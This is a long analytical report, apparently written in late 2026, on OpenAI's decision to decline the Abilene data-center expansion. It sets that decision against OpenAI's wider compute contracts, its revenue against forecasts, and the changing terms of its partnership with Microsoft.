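| September 2025 | Altman's internal goal of 250 GW by 2033 |
| Before February 2026 | Commitments of $1.4 trillion |
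| February 2026 | About $600 billion on computing through 2030 |
| April 2026 | 30 GW by 2030 |
| July 2026 | $856 billion on computing |

The July figure comes from an investor presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If it covers the same period as the February figure, OpenAI raised its planned spending by 43 percent within five months, and the Abilene decision came during that time. Such an increase would be hard to reconcile with a retreat that began in February and continued through the spring. The February figure still supports the idea that OpenAI scaled back its plans before it declined the expansion, since even $856 billion is well below $1.4 trillion.

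In early April, OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Reaching 30 GW by 2030 would require growth of about 74 percent a year, which is much slower than the yearly tripling since 2023 but starts from a far larger base. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts within a year.

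OpenAI had good reasons to sound confident in that memo, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and arguing that its computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic. In the memo, OpenAI called computing "a product constraint", meaning that a shortage limited what it could offer customers.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. It had secured more than 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Those 90 days began on January 29, so they include the weeks when OpenAI most likely declined the Abilene expansion. The expansion would have added 0.6 GW, about a fifth of what OpenAI secured elsewhere during roughly the same period.

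This is the strongest evidence from the spring against a general retreat. However, most of the 10 GW of "secured" computing capacity existed only as contracts and plans, although The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had reached that figure. OpenAI had less than 2 GW in use at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated in April that 0.6 GW was working at Abilene.

### Cancellations in Europe and new contracts in the United States

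OpenAI also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway, The Decoder reported. By October, OpenAI's data center portfolio included almost nothing in Europe, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's three reversals in the first four months of 2026, including Abilene, look more like a change in where it wanted to build than a reduction in the total, because it was signing much larger contracts in the United States at the same time. The reversals are still consistent with a retreat, and the British decision shows that OpenAI's demand for computing power depends on price. It might have used the British computers if electricity had cost less.

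In July, OpenAI announced a $30 billion, 3.2 GW campus in Georgia (Collins 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). According to Constantin, it was the first site that OpenAI designed and led itself. The price almost certainly excludes the chips. If 3.2 GW is total site power and the ratio of total to IT power is the same as at Abilene, the campus would have about 2.2 GW of IT power. Under Epoch AI's cost model, the land, buildings and utilities would cost about $26 billion and the computing equipment another $57 billion.

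In August, OpenAI made its largest new commitment, agreeing to rent about 8 GW of IT power for 20 years in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium processing plant (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI based the contract on its expected training needs and growing demand for its products.

The Ohio contract is about 13 times the size of the Abilene expansion, and its first 800 MW alone would nearly match the entire first Abilene campus. On this evidence, a loss of interest in very large sites was not why OpenAI turned down the expansion. In Georgia and Ohio, OpenAI is both building sites and renting computing, although the June headline *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) suggested that it had given up construction and would only rent.

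The Ohio campus, however, will not give OpenAI any computing power until 2028, when the first 800 MW is due, and construction will run through 2032. Most of the campus needs new power plants and transmission lines, along with permits and financing that the developer did not yet have in August. SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 GW of generation for it (SB Energy, 2026). Because little of the campus exists yet, the long contract is better evidence of what OpenAI expects to need than of what it needed in 2026.

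In November, two days after American voters approved dozens of measures to restrict data centers, OpenAI made new commitments to the communities where it builds. It promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, and to provide "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if a project is canceled or delayed, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. The company was evidently still planning to build more data centers.

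### Who pays if OpenAI leaves Ohio

Oracle is the tenant at Abilene, so lenders there don't rely directly on OpenAI for the rent. In Ohio, OpenAI is the tenant, and lenders have to consider whether a company that is still losing money can pay rent for 20 years. Nvidia agreed to reduce that risk by supporting the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, with an option covering the other 3.75 GW.

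Nvidia's agreement is closer to a guarantee than a spending commitment, because Nvidia may never have to pay most of the money. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) described it as an agreement to spend as much as $105 billion. If OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant, Nvidia would cover losses on the sale of the site up to that limit, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Constantin, citing an Axios report on a securities filing, says the guarantee covers lease and power payments. That would help explain its size, since at Epoch AI's average of $12 billion per gigawatt, 4.25 GW of land, buildings and utilities would cost only about $51 billion.

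Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion but reduced its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The reduction could mean that Nvidia became more cautious about OpenAI, although most of it would come from guaranteeing just over half the campus if the earlier figure covered all 8 GW. In that case, the support per gigawatt would have fallen by about a fifth, from $31 billion to $25 billion.

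In return for Nvidia's guarantee, the campus will use only Nvidia systems. Nvidia paid a deposit at Abilene for a similar reason, but the maximum guarantee in Ohio is 700 times as large. Nvidia's backing shows that it expects the site to be valuable, and suggests that OpenAI's own promise to pay was not enough to finance a campus of this size.

### Revenue grows, then falls behind the forecast

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, above its forecast of $10 billion, according to the Reuters report in The Manila Times. Lichtenberg and Roytburg's earlier figure of $20 billion was probably the annualized rate at the end of the year. But OpenAI missed its internal target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. By April, investors were asking whether revenue could keep up with $600 billion of spending, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s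 Dan Ives*.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound from a period of slower growth to demand for newer models and business products.

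OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current sales pace extended over a year) then stopped growing, at least briefly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, still 25 percent more than in the third. If the missed projection was for revenue, OpenAI had expected more than $15 billion.

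The pause also complicates OpenAI's argument that a shortage of computing was holding back its business. Between September and November, the capacity in use at Abilene rose by about a third, if Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings is right. Sales did not rise with it, which weakens the claim that more computers quickly produce more sales but doesn't prove that OpenAI had spare computers. OpenAI may have used the new chips to train models, which brings in no revenue at first. It had also cut its prices, so customers could have used more computing without paying more in total.

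OpenAI's finances were much stronger in November than when it declined the Abilene expansion, but they still fell far short of what its plans required. Its Oracle contract alone will average $60 billion a year from 2027, more than its total revenue at the November pace, so OpenAI will have to keep growing fast or raise money from investors to pay for it. If the $856 billion covers 2026 through 2030, computing will cost an average of $171 billion a year.

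Investors have so far been willing to fund OpenAI. In November, it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). But its adjusted losses were growing, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it "remains far off from profitability" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to burn through $278 billion in cash, an improvement on its previous projection but about 25 times the amount it raised in November. It also postponed any public sale of shares until 2027.

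The argument that OpenAI overcommitted is therefore strongest as a claim about money. OpenAI has signed contracts that its present business can't pay for, and it depends on growth and outside funding to cover the rest. That was true when it left Abilene and was still true in December. But OpenAI responded by taking on more commitments, so its finances alone can't explain why it refused this site.

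### How far ahead OpenAI can plan

The reports about Abilene are most relevant to how well OpenAI can predict its computing needs. Later accounts differ on what Bloomberg's sources meant by OpenAI's changing forecasts. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported that OpenAI had adjusted its forecasts, while Computing wrote that the company had been reluctant to provide them. Either would make planning difficult for a developer, which has to size buildings and order power equipment long before the customer arrives.

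OpenAI's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Revenue in 2025 was 30 percent above its projection, but ChatGPT's user numbers fell short, and results in the autumn of 2026 were below plan. Its spending figure went from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and then to $856 billion in less than a year, although the figures may cover different periods. Some uncertainty is unavoidable for a company growing this quickly, because a new model can attract customers faster than anyone can build a data center, and customers can leave if a competitor releases a better one.

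Frequent staff changes probably made planning harder. Constantin reported that Peter Hoeschele, a central figure in Stargate, had left for Meta with two colleagues, and that OpenAI's data center chief had also left. Katti took over Stargate in March, the month the Abilene expansion was dropped, and handed the work to Uday Ruddarraju in October. These changes came in a year when OpenAI repeatedly revised its computing plans, but they do not show who made the Abilene decision or whether it was a mistake.

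A customer that can't predict its needs has good reason to pay more for flexibility. OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted capacity in a form that "preserves flexibility as technology and demand evolve". It got some flexibility in Ohio, because it pays only as finished capacity becomes available and the developer will deliver the campus in stages through 2032. Nvidia's guarantee makes it easier for SB Energy to accept the risk that OpenAI will leave. At Abilene, Oracle would have had to bear that risk through its own lease, when some lenders already thought it depended too heavily on OpenAI.

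## Microsoft and OpenAI: from exclusive supplier to neighbor

OpenAI could plan 600 MW for one site and then take it from another because it no longer depended on a single supplier. Microsoft had been its exclusive supplier until January 2025. When Microsoft took over the expansion site in March 2026, Fortune ran the Associated Press article by O'Brien under a headline calling the move "a telling sign of how far they've drifted apart". The article itself more mildly described two companies "increasingly pursuing AI development separately" that were about to become neighbors.

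Microsoft once had the exclusive rights to supply OpenAI with computing and to sell access to OpenAI's models as a cloud provider. It gave up these rights at different times, and only the supply of computing is directly connected to Abilene.

### January 2025: a right of first refusal

The partnership dates from 2019. Microsoft provided money and computing, and in return it could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, such as Copilot. Other companies built on OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model, and that API ran only on Azure. Microsoft and OpenAI also paid each other a share of certain revenue.

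On January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft lost its position as OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing capacity, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego. It instead got a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a "new, large Azure commitment" of unpublished size. The API, the revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to the technology were to continue unchanged through 2030.

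Microsoft's right of first refusal was still in force that summer, when OpenAI agreed to the 4.5 GW deal with Oracle and began discussing the Abilene expansion. If Microsoft and OpenAI followed their contract, OpenAI moved a very large part of its future computing to Oracle with the consent of Microsoft, which either turned the business down or regarded it as covered by its January approval. Microsoft could well have turned it down, since it was slowing some of its own construction in the spring of 2025.

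### October 2025: a smaller stake and a $250 billion order

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's most recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 percent.

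Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's future computing, and in the same agreement OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The announcement gives no period for the purchase, so OpenAI's required annual spending can't be calculated.

Several other terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel now had to confirm it. Until then, Microsoft kept its exclusive license, OpenAI's API stayed on Azure, and the companies kept sharing revenue. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI.

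Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the agreement limited how much computing it could use for those models. The limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

By the time OpenAI turned down the expansion in early 2026, then, it owed Microsoft no explanation and no second offer.

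### February 2026: Amazon invests

On February 27, 2026, a week before Bloomberg reported that the Abilene expansion had been dropped, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the largest rival to Microsoft's Azure. Amazon committed up to $50 billion of a $110 billion round, The Next Web reported. OpenAI promised to use 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips and added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion contract with AWS, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

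Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that their own terms had not changed. The difficulty was the API, because Amazon was going to run a "stateful" service for AI agents, which keeps track of an agent's memory, tools and permissions between requests. An ordinary API is "stateless", so each request has to contain everything the model needs. In the statement, Microsoft claimed exclusivity only for stateless APIs and said that Azure would host any stateless requests arising from the Amazon partnership. Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents, would similarly be split between the two clouds, running on AWS for customers who bought it through Amazon and on Azure for those who bought it from OpenAI.

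In the statement, issued a month before the lease, Microsoft also repeated that OpenAI could commit to "additional compute elsewhere" with other companies, and gave Stargate as an example.

### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

The division between stateless and stateful services lasted two months. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27, and OpenAI posted the same terms. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but OpenAI may license the same technology to others.

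Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells on Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described this as what Microsoft got in return for giving up exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. Under the October terms, these payments would have stopped once the panel confirmed AGI. They no longer depend on AGI, so Microsoft accepted a cap on the total and got a firm end date.

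Azure remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products will ship there first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to" support them. Read literally, the exception requires Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) took it to mean that either is enough, which is more likely what the companies intended. The announcement also doesn't define "first", as Index.vn pointed out, so it could mean months of exclusive sales or only a place among the launch partners.

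AWS started offering OpenAI models the next day. Foley noted that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so the amendment partly approved what was already happening. According to Index.vn, the amendment also removed the possibility that Microsoft would sue over the Amazon agreement.

| | Before 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can buy computing | Microsoft | Elsewhere if Microsoft passes or has given approval | Anywhere | Anywhere |
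| New Azure purchases | n/a | "Large", amount unpublished | $250 billion | None announced |
| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Both ways, through 2030 | Until a panel confirms AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft only, through 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Yes | Through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI, lasting through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who can sell the API | Azure and OpenAI, on Azure only | Same | Same, until AGI | Any cloud provider |

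Microsoft and OpenAI do not seem to have amended their agreement again in 2026 after April. On July 28, Afaq Wajdan Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but every term he reported matches the April agreement. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year that ended on June 30, names only the October and April agreements.

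### What OpenAI still pays Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their contracts, but the money passing between them has grown. Microsoft owns so much of OpenAI that accounting rules treat the two as related parties and require Microsoft to disclose their dealings. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue-share payments. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills.

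Microsoft recorded $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter alone, about 11 percent of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is two-thirds more than the average quarter of the year before, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. OpenAI's own revenue from all its customers in those three months was also about $10 billion, which leaves it to cover its other costs largely with investors' money.

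Microsoft's future sales depend on OpenAI even more. Microsoft reported that its commercial customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of future revenue as of the end of December 2025. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of that, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the January earnings call. That comes to about $281 billion, only a little more than the October order. When analysts raised concerns about this concentration, management replied that the other 55 percent had grown 28 percent in a year.

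Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that around 70 percent of the company's AI revenue came from OpenAI. The exact share depends on what counts as AI revenue, but the $10 billion quarter makes a very high share believable.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25 percent by June 2026. The annual report attributes the decline over the year to OpenAI's restructuring and fundraising, so it doesn't indicate that Microsoft was selling shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI reportedly reached in November, a quarter of the company would be worth roughly $310 billion, compared with the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid in.

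### Microsoft's own models, and Anthropic's

Microsoft has meanwhile been developing its own models, called MAI. By April 2026 it was using MAI models to generate images in Bing and PowerPoint, and was preparing to use another to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. It told investors that early results showed the speech model using its chips 67 percent more efficiently. The first outside customers included Shutterstock and the advertising company WPP.

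These specialized models didn't replace the ones OpenAI supplied for Copilot's harder work. On the same call, Microsoft said it was also building on OpenAI's technology to reduce its costs. Microsoft challenged OpenAI more directly in June. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported that Microsoft had developed its own models in OpenAI's main line of business and was now free to compete with OpenAI. Microsoft released more of its own models in November (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*).

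Microsoft also works with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Malik reported that Microsoft has added Claude models to parts of Copilot. Microsoft also owns shares in Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on them in the quarter that ended in June (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic has committed to buy an average of nearly $7 billion of computing a year from Microsoft, less than a third of what Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in its last fiscal year.

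For some tasks, Microsoft can now offer customers a good AI product without OpenAI, and it has a second large buyer for its computing capacity. It would still find OpenAI's business very hard to replace.

### OpenAI's other clouds

OpenAI has gone further in spreading its purchases among suppliers. Its contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion, its October order from Microsoft $250 billion, and its two AWS agreements $138 billion. The contracts cover different periods, so they can't be compared year by year, but Microsoft's share of the total is a little over a third. Before 2025 Microsoft's share would have been 100%. By contract value Oracle is OpenAI's biggest supplier, although Azure is called its primary cloud partner.

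Like Microsoft in earlier years, Amazon in 2026 is an investor in OpenAI that also sells it computing and distributes its products. But Amazon never got exclusive rights to OpenAI's models.

Relations have sometimes been tense. Sean Endicott of Windows Central contrasted the friendly tone of the April announcement with a memo that had leaked the week before, and wrote that the companies were still at odds in several areas. Companies can make very large purchases from each other despite such friction. OpenAI needs more computing than any one supplier can easily provide, and Microsoft has said it is short of capacity itself.

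### Who will use Microsoft's computers at Abilene

Microsoft has not said whether the Abilene buildings are for its own models, for Azure customers or for OpenAI. Its only published explanation is Noelle Walsh's remark in Crusoe's announcement about growing customer demand for AI.

Epoch AI lists the user as "Microsoft (likely)", marking this as an inference. Epoch AI records the owner of the chips separately from their user, so the entry suggests that Epoch AI doesn't expect a single outside company to take the whole site. The entry doesn't show whether the site would serve Copilot, Microsoft's research or a mixture of Azure customers, since Microsoft would operate the computers in each case.

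OpenAI could be one of those customers. It still has a great deal of Azure computing to buy, and it would be natural for Microsoft to supply some of it from a large new site with the latest chips. But Abilene could cover only a small part of the order. Oracle's contract works out at about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, Abilene's 672 MW would bring in around $9 billion a year, and OpenAI could rent both buildings for more than 25 years before spending $250 billion.

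OpenAI's models may well run in the buildings even if OpenAI rents nothing at the site, because Microsoft can use the models in Copilot until the end of 2032 and sells them to Azure customers.

Microsoft may not have a particular use in mind for the Abilene site. In September 2026 it was planning to grow from about 12 GW of data centers to more than 38 GW by 2032 and was still turning customers away, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Parekh (2026) in *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161*. The 900 MW at Abilene is less than 4 percent of that increase, and a company adding this much capacity can decide who gets a building when it opens.

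Satya Nadella had earlier said on a podcast that he expected a surplus of computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and looked forward to renting cheaply then, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. Microsoft leased the Abilene site anyway, and its first building there is due to get power in mid-2027. Either Nadella had changed his mind by March, or Microsoft needed the space too much to wait for a better price.

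### How much the lease reveals

Microsoft leased the Abilene site from Crusoe. It made no deal there with OpenAI, which had never held a lease on the site that it could transfer.

The lease shows that the two companies now plan their computing separately. Before 2025, Microsoft would have decided for both whether to take a site like this. In early 2026, OpenAI turned down the site because it wanted newer chips elsewhere, and Microsoft leased it within weeks. But the contracts had allowed separate planning since January 2025 and had not required joint planning since October, so the lease revealed little to anyone who had read them.

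The April amendment is much better evidence for O'Brien's description, because Microsoft gave up a right that had helped it sell Azure for years. But the amendment came a month after the article, and no source connects it with Abilene. "Drifted apart" fairly describes the companies' products and choice of partners, but not their finances, since in the autumn of 2026 Microsoft was earning more from OpenAI than ever before and still owned about a quarter of it.

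Meta was also negotiating for the site in March. If Crusoe had chosen Meta, every agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI would have been the same, but nobody would have written the headline about the two companies drifting apart.
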